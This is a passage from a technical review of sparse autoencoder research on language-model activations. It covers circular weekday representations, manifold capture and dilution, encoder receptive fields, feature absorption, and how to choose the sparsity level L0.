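These experiments show that the position on the circle carries the starting day into the computation, but not how the network adds two days to it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the related model Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for such problems rather than rotating a point around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

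Their evidence comes from swapping parts of activations between prompts. Up to the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, and more than 95 per cent of the answers changed as predicted. After this MLP, they could no longer cleanly swap the starting month, which suggests that the network had already combined the two. But they couldn't reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the intermediate result from a month problem into an ordinary addition problem, the model often output the sum, such as 14, and sometimes the sum plus 100. Its outputs also differed for 9 and 21, although both stand for September.

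The addition itself also seems to involve circles, but their periods are 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and could use them to steer the model's answers about months and weekdays, though they had to multiply the strength of these components by 10. Multidimensional representations therefore still play a part in the calculation, but the weekday circle is better described as a way of storing the input than as the mechanism of addition.

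### A ring or seven spokes

The points between two days on the circle may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activation towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday, which is consistent with the circle representing continuous time. If it does, a list of seven days leaves out the intermediate values as well as the order.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but interpreted it differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the plane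 of the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

The team also moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was small near each day and large in between, as if the network were switching between seven states. The same intervention at layer 28, close to the output, changed the behaviour smoothly, so smooth changes from late interventions are weak evidence of a continuous representation. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. As the sentences became less certain, the activations moved inwards along the line for one day, which the team calls a spoke.

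A single latent can fully describe a spoke, because a spoke is one direction with a variable strength. If Gupta and colleagues are right, describing the days with seven latents loses their order but no intermediate values. Their result may not extend far beyond weekdays, because weekdays are discrete and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour. They also acknowledge that the network's scores for the names of the days account for part of the stepwise pattern, and that low sensitivity is not an established sign of a distinct state.

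### Capture, tiling and dilution

Separate latents need less total activation even when a concept fills the whole circle. Activating the Monday and Tuesday latents at about 0.55 each reconstructs a point halfway between the two days, for a total of 1.11, while the axis code needs 1.33. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this more generally for manifolds, which are smooth shapes such as curves and surfaces. They assume that an activation is a sum of points, one from each active concept's manifold. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every manifold is a line.

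In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents S is enough to reconstruct every point x on it:

‖x − Σᵢ∈S fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here fᵢ(x) and dᵢ are as before, ε is the permitted error, and S may contain no more latents than the space around the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different regions. Tiling can be clean, which the team calls shattering, or mixed, which they call dilution.

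| Regime | Size of the group | Latents active at one point | Joint activity within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | As small as the dimension allows | The whole group | Latents are active together |
| Shattering | Larger | One or very few | Latents exclude each other |
| Dilution | Larger, often by a factor of ten | Several with overlapping roles | Some pairs coincide, others exclude each other |

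The day code is an example of shattering. The axis code is close to capture, but it needs four latents because strengths cannot be negative.

Bhalla and colleagues also proved a condition for capture. Let k be the dimension of the space around the manifold and μ the largest cosine similarity, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the dictionary. If k of the directions span this space and μ is below 1/(2k − 1), then low reconstruction error implies capture. The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised procedure that searches for the best code for each activation. For a circle, k is 2, so μ must be below 1/3. Neighbouring day latents have a similarity of 0.62, so the theorem does not apply to a dictionary that contains them.

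To create artificial data, the team embedded 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions and made each activation by adding points from four of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAEs split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, dilution occurred.

In the main test, the team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens of text. They then collected activations for concepts such as age, temperature, colour, years and days, and added latents one at a time to see how many were needed to reconstruct each shape. Averaged over concepts and SAEs, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shapes occupy. The team concludes that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.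 Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The latents for days divided the space around the circle into one region per day.

When Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different types, the directions matched poorly, but the patterns of activity over a given manifold matched well. This supports the idea that SAEs can disagree because they cover the same curve with different directions. However, they varied the type of SAE rather than the random seed, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose measured comes from manifolds.

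### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Even if every concept lies on a line and activations are exact weighted sums, there may be no linear function that recovers the weights. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish linear representation, where activations have the form x = Dz for some list of concept weights z, from linear accessibility, where a linear function of x recovers z.

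The three directions at 120 degrees from the first section show the difference. Suppose that up to two of the concepts can be present at once, with positive strengths. A vector v that reads off the strength of concept 1 would have to satisfy

v · d₁ = 1, v · d₂ = 0, v · d₃ = 0

The three directions add up to zero, so the three readings must also add up to zero. Here they add up to 1, so no such v exists. Adding a ReLU doesn't help, because it leaves the reading unchanged whenever concept 1 is active, so the same equations would still have to hold. But a different procedure can recover the strengths. The activation (0.5, 0.87) lies between d₁ and d₂, so we can set the third strength to zero and solve for the other two, which correctly gives 1 and 1.

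O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved a general version of this limit in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If there are more concepts than dimensions and at least two can be active at once, an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover the best sparse code for every activation, even when that code is unique. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with more layers produced more interpretable latents.

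How much this matters depends on the number of concepts. If a network has n concepts and at most k are active at once, the required number of dimensions is roughly:

Nonlinear recovery: k · ln(n/k)

Linear recovery: (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k)

With a million concepts and 100 active at once, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. But the formulas omit constant factors, and nobody knows the true values of n and k for a language model, so this comparison makes a gap plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

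The team tested the idea on artificial data with known concepts. Each method had to detect whether one concept was stronger than 0.5 in combinations of concepts it had not seen in training. FISTA, an iterative procedure that searches for a sparse code separately for each activation, was about 97 per cent accurate for 50 to 10,000 concepts when given the true directions. When it also had to learn the directions, it still beat a linear probe for up to 500 concepts, in one case by 92 to 83 per cent, but fell behind with more. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations for any number of concepts tested.

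The SAEs' simple encoder is a real limitation, but in these experiments learning the dictionary was the larger problem. When the team kept the SAEs' directions and replaced the encoder with FISTA, the codes did not meaningfully improve, because many of the directions were wrong and no encoder can compensate for that.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8 per cent for FISTA with a learned dictionary, 95.6 per cent for linear probes on the raw activations and 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE. Since the probes did so well, a linear method must be able to recover most of what these tasks require. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect linear probes to fail when known combinations of concepts are withheld, but they note that no public benchmark does this in natural text.

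### Evidence against lines from a method that uses lines

Much of the evidence that some concepts have more than one dimension comes from SAEs, even though SAEs describe everything as a sum of single directions. Engels and colleagues found their circles by clustering SAE latents. This was possible because an SAE has to reconstruct the activations. The assumption of lines affects how the SAE describes a circle, but if the reconstruction is accurate, the combined output of the latents preserves the circle's shape, even though no single latent shows it.

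The plane that the team found with SAE latents transferred to another layer better than the one they found with labels. They measured the effect of an intervention as the original answer's score minus the new answer's score, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where they had found both planes, the plane found with labels did slightly better, with −2.58 against −2.01. At layer 6, the same SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the plane found with labels had no effect, with 0.03. The team cautiously suggests that the SAE plane may be a truer, or at least more robust, representation.

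A researcher could also train a linear probe for each day of the week and compare the angles between the probes' directions, which could reveal a circle, but they would first have to think of probing for the days.

The clustering does rely on further assumptions, however. It treats similar directions as parts of the same concept, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is often wrong, because latents that cover distant parts of a shape can point in very different directions. They grouped latents by their joint activity instead, using a model from statistical physics:

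p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, hᵢ accounts for how often it is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures whether latents i and j tend to coincide or exclude each other, controlling for the other latents. For nine latents belonging to colours, days and temperature, these couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while cosine similarity did not. This test was small, and the team had used labels to select the latents. When applied to a whole SAE without labels, the method also found a manifold the team had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

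It is less clear how much such methods miss. Engels and colleagues recognised only a few shapes among their 1,000 clusters. They could not say whether few exist, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering method was too weak to find them. They also knew to look for circles, which were familiar from earlier work on small networks trained on modular arithmetic. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping latents after training as a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups unreliable. Grouping also cannot restore any part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

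The circles also challenge only the claim that each concept lies along one line. A circle fits inside a plane, and an activation can still be the sum of a point in that plane and the contributions of other concepts. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their circles linear in this wider sense. It would be harder to use an SAE to show that activations are not sums of concepts. If a network combined two concepts in some other way, the SAE might reconstruct the result poorly or use an extra latent for the combination, but a dictionary of the wrong size could also cause either outcome.

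## The encoder function and the shapes of concept it can isolate

Even if a network builds its activations by adding up concepts, an SAE needs an encoder that can detect when each concept is present. Researchers usually interpret a latent from the inputs that activate it, so they can match it to a single concept only if it is active on that concept's inputs and on few others. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed that the encoder function limits which sets of inputs a latent can pick out. They trained four types of SAE on the same data and found that the types isolated different concepts.

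### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

The three common encoders first compute a score for each latent, uᵢ = wᵢ · x + aᵢ. They differ in how they turn scores into strengths:

ReLU: fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > 0, otherwise 0

JumpReLU: fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ ≥ θᵢ, otherwise 0

TopK: fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is positive and among the k largest scores, otherwise 0

Here θᵢ is a threshold above zero. Suppose four latents have scores of 3, 1, 0.2 and −2. ReLU gives strengths of 3, 1, 0.2 and 0, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 gives 3, 1, 0 and 0, and TopK with k = 1 gives 3, 0, 0 and 0. A ReLU encoder could also set the third strength to 0 by lowering every constant aᵢ by 0.5, but this would reduce the first two strengths to 2.5 and 0.5, whereas JumpReLU leaves them at 3 and 1.

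Hindupur and colleagues describe these functions as projections. A projection replaces the list of scores u with the closest list in a permitted set S:

Π(u) = the list π in S that minimises ‖π − u‖²

ReLU projects onto the set S of lists without negative numbers, so it maps (3, 1, 0.2, −2) to the closest such list, (3, 1, 0.2, 0). For TopK, the lists in S must also have at most k nonzero entries. With k = 1, TopK keeps the 3, because setting an entry to zero adds its square to the squared distance, and 3 is the largest entry. JumpReLU combines two projections, one onto the lists without negative numbers and one onto lists of zeros and ones. SAE training therefore searches only the codes that a linear map followed by the chosen function can produce.

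### Where a latent can be active

A latent's receptive field, a term Hindupur and colleagues borrow from neuroscience, is the set of activations on which the latent is active, {x : fᵢ(x) > 0}. For a ReLU latent, this set is the half-space wᵢ · x + aᵢ > 0, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary (a straight line in two dimensions). JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can therefore match a concept exactly only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides its activations from all others.

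Whether a TopK latent is active depends on the other latents. In the version the team analysed, the scores have no constant aᵢ, so latent i outranks latent j when (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x > 0. Doubling x doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the direction of x determines which latents are active. A latent's receptive field is a union of pyramids whose tips meet at the origin, or at another shared point if the SAE first subtracts a constant vector. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in their angle as seen from that point. It also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, because it allows k latents for every activation, however many the concept needs.

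The linear representation hypothesis doesn't imply that concepts are linearly separable. In the first section's example of three directions at 120 degrees, with at most two concepts present at once, the activations d₂ + 0.1d₁ = (−0.4, 0.87) and d₃ + 0.1d₁ = (−0.4, −0.87) both contain concept 1. Their midpoint, (−0.4, 0), equals 0.4d₂ + 0.4d₃ and doesn't contain concept 1. Any half-space that includes the first two points also includes their midpoint, so no ReLU latent can be active exactly when concept 1 is present.

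### Clusters that a straight line can't separate

To test what happens when linear separability fails, the team generated six round clusters of points in two dimensions and treated each cluster as a concept. The centres are 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, and their distances from it alternate between 1 and 3. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest. The inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster.

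The team trained SAEs with 128 latents at several levels of sparsity. They measured how well a latent matches a concept with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the latent's activating points that belong to the concept. Recall, R, is the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. An F1 of 1 means the latent is active on the whole concept and on nothing else.

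The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but no more than about 0.5 for an inner one. The likely reason is that a half-plane facing an inner cluster directly also contains its two outer neighbours, so R is 1, P is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5. A half-plane facing 30 degrees to the side can do better, with an F1 of 0.67, because it can contain the inner cluster and only one outer neighbour. The low score is therefore due to both the shape of the receptive field and the particular half-planes that training found.

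TopK did rather poorly on both kinds of cluster, even though the clusters differ in angle, as TopK assumes. When many latents could be active, it reconstructed the points better than the other SAEs, but only by using two latents as coordinate axes. An encoder that could isolate a concept won't necessarily do so, because the loss rewards reconstruction rather than isolation.

### Several latents together

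A concept that no single latent isolates may still be recoverable from a group of latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, confirmed that single ReLU latents are active on half-spaces and worked out what changes when several latents must be active at once. Let C be the concept's activations, D all other activations, and conv the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains a given set. Apart from a technical condition on points at the edges, C is separable under these conditions:

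By one ReLU latent: conv(C) and conv(D) don't overlap

By several ReLU latents together: conv(C) and D don't overlap

The inner clusters of the previous experiment fail the first condition because they lie inside the hull of the outer clusters. If we ignore the few stray points, they meet the second because no other cluster lies inside them. The intersection of several half-planes can isolate an inner cluster, even though each half-plane also contains other points.

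The team tested this on eight two-dimensional clusters of their own. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, while seven latents together reached 0.887. With TopK, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three. These are the best results from ten random seeds. Combining latents also helped with a cluster that was easy to separate. In one ReLU SAE, its F1 rose from 0.475 with one latent to 0.996 with three. A low F1 for single latents is therefore weak evidence that a concept isn't linearly separable, since the SAE may have learned badly placed boundaries.

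This result softens the conclusion of Hindupur and colleagues, but it offers limited help with unsupervised discovery. Zhang and colleagues chose the latents for each group by ranking them on their F1 for a labelled concept, which requires having the concept in mind already. The two conditions also concern which half-spaces exist, not whether training will find them.

Some shapes are impossible to isolate with a group of ReLU latents that must all be active. A group that covers a whole ring also covers whatever lies in the middle, because the ring's convex hull includes its centre. Hindupur and colleagues cite the weekday circles as evidence of concepts that aren't linearly separable. This could be true of the circle as a whole, but a straight line can separate any single day from the others, as the Tuesday latent in the previous section does.

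### Concepts with different numbers of dimensions

The second assumption of TopK, that all concepts need the same number of latents, failed more clearly. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, but have about the same total variance. They trained SAEs with 512 latents on these data, using values of k from 4 to 256 for TopK.

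TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. It reached this level at k = 8 for the 6-dimensional cluster. No small k therefore worked for all five clusters. With k = 32, the SAE had enough active latents for the three simplest clusters but not for the other two. The number of active latents in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs varied with the cluster, and these SAEs explained at least 80 per cent of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings.

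The team tried only powers of two for k, and each cluster's number of dimensions is two less than a power of two. The experiment therefore places the threshold for the 6-dimensional cluster between 4 and 8 but can't show that it is exactly 6. The result may not hold for BatchTopK, which the team didn't train and which can use more latents for some inputs than for others. Raising k for every input has its own drawbacks, which concern the choice of sparsity.

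### An encoder built from stated assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two properties that they expected concepts to have, curved boundaries and different numbers of dimensions, and designed an encoder to suit them. They call it SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the distance to that point:

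uᵢ = −β ‖x − wᵢ‖²

The encoder then projects the scores onto the lists that have no negative entries and add up to 1. This projection, known as sparsemax, subtracts the same number τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

fᵢ = max(uᵢ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that Σᵢ fᵢ = 1

Suppose β is 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.4 and 2. The scores are −0.1, −0.4 and −2, τ is −0.75, and the strengths are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the second squared distance were 1.4 instead, τ would be −1.1 and the strengths would be 1, 0 and 0. The number of active latents varies with the activation. Because the latents compete and their scores depend on distance, each one is active in a region near its prototype, and this region can have many flat sides.

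The usual penalty on total strength would have no effect here, since the strengths always add up to 1. SpaDE instead adds the penalty Σᵢ fᵢ ‖x − wᵢ‖², which draws prototypes towards the activations that use them.

| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Concepts that fit | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | Linearly separable | Variable |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | Linearly separable | Variable |
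| TopK | Union of pyramids with a shared tip | Separated by angle, with equal numbers of dimensions | At most k |
| SpaDE | Many-sided region near a prototype | Separated by distance | Variable |

On the six clusters, SpaDE latents reached an F1 of 1 for both inner and outer clusters. On the five clusters with different dimensions, one setting of SpaDE used almost exactly as many latents for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions. These results support the idea that an encoder works well when its assumptions fit the data. They don't show that SpaDE is better in general, because well-separated round clusters are exactly what a distance-based encoder assumes. The team acknowledges this assumption and doesn't claim that SpaDE is always the best choice. They also warn that it can split a concept into overly specialised latents, and in the two-dimensional experiment its codes divided one cluster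 in two.

A more serious limitation is that the team studied mutually exclusive concepts, whereas in superposition several concepts can be present at once. Suppose concept A adds (3, 0) to an activation and concept B adds (0, 3), so that the four combinations lie at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). The half-plane where the first coordinate exceeds 1.5 contains only the two points with A, so a single ReLU latent can isolate A. SpaDE would probably place a prototype near each of the four points, giving one latent to A alone and another to A with B. Ten independent concepts would produce 1,024 combinations. Half-spaces suit such data better than regions around a point do. Hindupur and colleagues maintain that their general argument about encoder assumptions still holds when concepts overlap, but their experiments don't test that case.

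### Tests on trained networks

The team also tested all four SAE types on activations from real networks. They first trained small transformers on the artificial English-like grammar that Menon and colleagues had used, and treated parts of speech such as nouns and verbs as the concepts. The activations for each part of speech formed a cluster, and the clusters differed in their number of dimensions, so TopK needed a different k for each part of speech to bring the error below 5 per cent. The best SpaDE latents reached an F1 score of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech. The comparison favoured the other SAEs, because the team reported their best results from a range of settings but kept the SpaDE settings that had worked on the artificial clusters.

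The image experiment used DINOv2, a public vision model, and about 15,000 photographs from ten classes. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores in every class and reached 1 for four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. Other SpaDE latents picked out parts of images, such as hands, fins and windows. But the SAEs had only 200 latents each, and the ten classes are again mutually exclusive labels.

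Zhang and colleagues ran the newer model DINOv3 on photographs from the same ten classes. For tench, the F1 score rose from 0.446 with one ReLU latent to 0.768 with five. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, it rose only from 0.541 with one latent to 0.590 with three. Of the 15 concepts from the two data sets, 13 had their best ReLU score with a group of latents. With both ReLU and TopK considered, 12 of the 15 had their best score with a single TopK latent. A TopK latent is active on only part of a half-space, because it is inactive wherever enough other latents rank above it. This competition can give one latent a complicated boundary that would take several ReLU latents to reproduce.

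A mismatch can also arise because a latent tracks a different concept from the intended one, in which case changing the shape of its receptive field to fit the intended concept better would not help. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and looked for latents that correspond to the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it. Only 5 per cent of these latents closely matched the letter. One for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and such latents seemed to detect a letter near the start of a token rather than at the very start.

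Hindupur and colleagues conclude that there may be no single best SAE and recommend tailoring the encoder to what researchers already know about the geometry of the activations. Researchers who follow this advice can still train an SAE without naming any concepts first, but they need a view about what shapes concepts have.

### Concepts with two opposite ends

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK also prevent strengths from being negative. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) traces this restriction to the penalties behind the three functions. It shows that the first step of a standard iterative method for finding sparse codes gives ReLU if the penalty is on total strength, JumpReLU if it is on the number of active latents, and TopK if that number has a fixed limit. The step gives these functions only if each penalty also forbids negative strengths.

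If a network represents male and female as opposite ends of one direction, a standard SAE needs two latents for it. An alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. For the scores 3, 1, 0.2 and −2 with k = 2, TopK gives 3, 1, 0 and 0, while AbsTopK gives 3, 0, 0 and −2. Its developers compared pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman" and found an AbsTopK latent with a positive strength for "man" and a negative one for "woman".

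AbsTopK has been compared with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on eight layers from four language models. One test measured whether removing latents made a classifier of professions or reviews rely less on a misleading cue such as gender, and AbsTopK did best on all eight layers. In a test of how well a few latents reveal labelled concepts, it did best on six layers and worst on the other two. AbsTopK was also more effective than the other SAEs at steering two of the models towards refusing harmful requests, but a direction computed from labelled examples was slightly more effective than AbsTopK in three of four comparisons.

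The evidence on AbsTopK's reconstruction error conflicts. Zhu and colleagues report lower error for AbsTopK in most settings, whereas Nelson and colleagues found higher error than with TopK on Pythia-160M and DINOv2, and suggest that differences in training may explain the discrepancy. Nelson and colleagues point out that allowing negative strengths effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. A comparison at equal dictionary size therefore favours AbsTopK even if the network has few concepts with two ends.

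Removing the restriction on signs adds the assumption that opposite directions belong to the same concept. This is plausible for gender, but superposition can place unrelated concepts in roughly opposite directions, and AbsTopK could then assign both to one latent. Negative scores can also be interference, as in the three-concept example from the first section, where setting them to zero gave the correct strengths when only one concept was present.

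## The sparsity penalty and the concepts it merges or splits

A linear probe can predict a token's first letter from a language model's activations, so each letter has a linear boundary that a single ReLU latent could match. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that SAE latents identify first letters less reliably than probes do, and traced part of the problem to the sparsity penalty.

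One of their examples is a latent in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. It is active on most tokens that begin with S and detects them with an F1 score of 0.81, so anyone looking at the texts that activate it would label it "starts with S". But it is inactive on the token "short", where a more specific latent that responds to variants of the word "short" is active instead.

The team then checked which latent carried the information about the letter. The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong on this token as the main latent is on other words, so it added a similar amount of the letter's direction to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero made the model much less confident that "short" begins with S, and no other latent had a comparable effect.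 The effect disappeared when the team removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test. For this one word, the specific latent represented the general concept in place of the main latent, which the team calls absorption.

### How common absorption is

To look for absorption systematically, Chanin and colleagues gave models prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word. Their method has four steps:

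1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word.
2. Find the latent that best detects the letter, and add further latents as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive.
4. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer. Count the word as a case of absorption if one latent clearly contributes most and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

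The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The second step excludes harmless splitting. In one SAE, for example, one latent responded to lowercase l and another to uppercase L. Together they cover the letter, and a researcher can easily recognise both.

The team applied the method to SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma-2-2B. They also trained their own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested several hundred SAEs and found absorption in every one. The absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, but it varied so much between letters and between SAEs that an average would be a poor guide to any particular latent.

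These rates are probably too low. The method misses cases where several latents share the letter's direction or where the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model then moves the information about the letter to the last token of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word itself no longer changes the answer.

Changing the L0 did not solve the problem. Latents from SAEs with a low L0 were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while latents from SAEs with a high L0 had the opposite fault. No SAE matched the probe. The team could detect the missed words only because they had labels for every word. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate a latent never sees the texts on which it should have been active but wasn't.

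### Why training rewards absorption

Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for "short", where g and s are perpendicular unit vectors. Most words that begin with S have the activation g, if we ignore everything else about them. The word "short" always involves both concepts, so its activation is g + s.

An ideal dictionary would contain g and s. An absorbing dictionary contains g and the direction halfway between the two, (g + s)/√2. Both reconstruct all the words exactly:

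| Word | Ideal dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Other words with S | 1 · g | 1 · g |
| "short" | 1 · g + 1 · s | 1.41 · (g + s)/√2 |
| Active latents for "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Total strength for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

A ReLU encoder can compute the absorbing code. If the general latent has encoder weights g − s, its strength is 1 on g and 0 on g + s, so it switches off exactly when the word is "short". The two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, so only the penalty distinguishes them. The penalty is lower for the absorbing dictionary, whether it counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

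Training can also reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider intermediate dictionaries in which the specific latent has the direction s + δg and the general latent has the strength 1 − δ on "short". As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays exact and the penalty falls steadily. Their proof lets the specific direction grow longer at no cost, so the total strength falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty also takes the length of the direction into account, as in the loss from the first section, the total for "short" is

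1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 to 1.41.

The team confirmed the effect on artificial data with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one of the rare concepts could occur only together with the common one, its latent absorbed the common concept. The concepts were linear and sparse, and the dictionary had the correct size, so absorption can occur even when all three assumptions hold. It can also occur when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the rare concept occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time, the common concept's latent still dropped from a strength of 1 to 0.67 whenever both concepts were present. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on total strength, also showed absorption, because using one latent instead of two allows another latent to be active elsewhere.

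Dorrell later reached the same conclusion more generally by proving that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is. The ideal dictionary above breaks this rule, because its "short" latent is active only when its "starts with S" latent is. The proof concerns the best possible codes, with no restriction on the encoder, so a more powerful encoder would not prevent absorption. Dorrell also warns that when a general latent splits into specific ones in a larger dictionary, as with the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, the split is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept. Dictionary learning splits hierarchies anyway. Tang and colleagues add that hierarchies create absorbing solutions at which training can get stuck.

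Chanin and colleagues suggest several possible remedies, including penalties that group latents or arrange them in a hierarchy. These penalties would replace the assumption that all latents are alike with an assumption about how concepts depend on one another.

### When L0 is wrong

Absorption involves pairs of concepts in which one never occurs without the other. Weaker correlations also cause problems if the SAE has too few active latents (a low L0). Researchers usually treat L0 as a matter of preference. They plot reconstruction error against L0 for several types of SAE and prefer the type with the lowest error at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of concepts actually present, and that an SAE with any other value learns the wrong directions.

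A small example shows why a low L0 is harmful. Suppose concepts A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE without a constant vector may use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, it reconstructs either concept perfectly when it occurs alone, but when both are present it must leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Tilting each direction 10 degrees towards the other raises the error for a single concept from 0 to 0.03 but lowers the error for the pair from 1 to 0.66. The tilted directions have the lower average error if the pair makes up more than about 8 per cent of the inputs, and a smaller tilt lowers the average error even for rarer pairs.

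Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this with five perpendicular concepts, of which two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The team then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four concepts each picked up a positive component of the fifth. When the correlation was negative, they picked up a negative component instead. Since the presence of one topic in a text usually rules out most others, the team expects many such negative components in language models. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

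In a larger test with 50 correlated concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 11 again recovered every concept. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed concepts but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. That SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0. A plot of error against L0 would therefore lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary. The team also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it.

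The starting L0 also matters. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 still found the correct concepts, but one that started at 2 kept many incorrect latents even after its L0 reached 11.

With a real network nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain parts of the same concepts, their directions should overlap more, which one can measure without any labels:

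c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

On the artificial data, c was lowest at the true L0. The team then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0, and tested how well a few latents could detect labelled concepts in more than 100 tasks. For both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs with an L0 just above that point did best on the tasks. Many public SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100.

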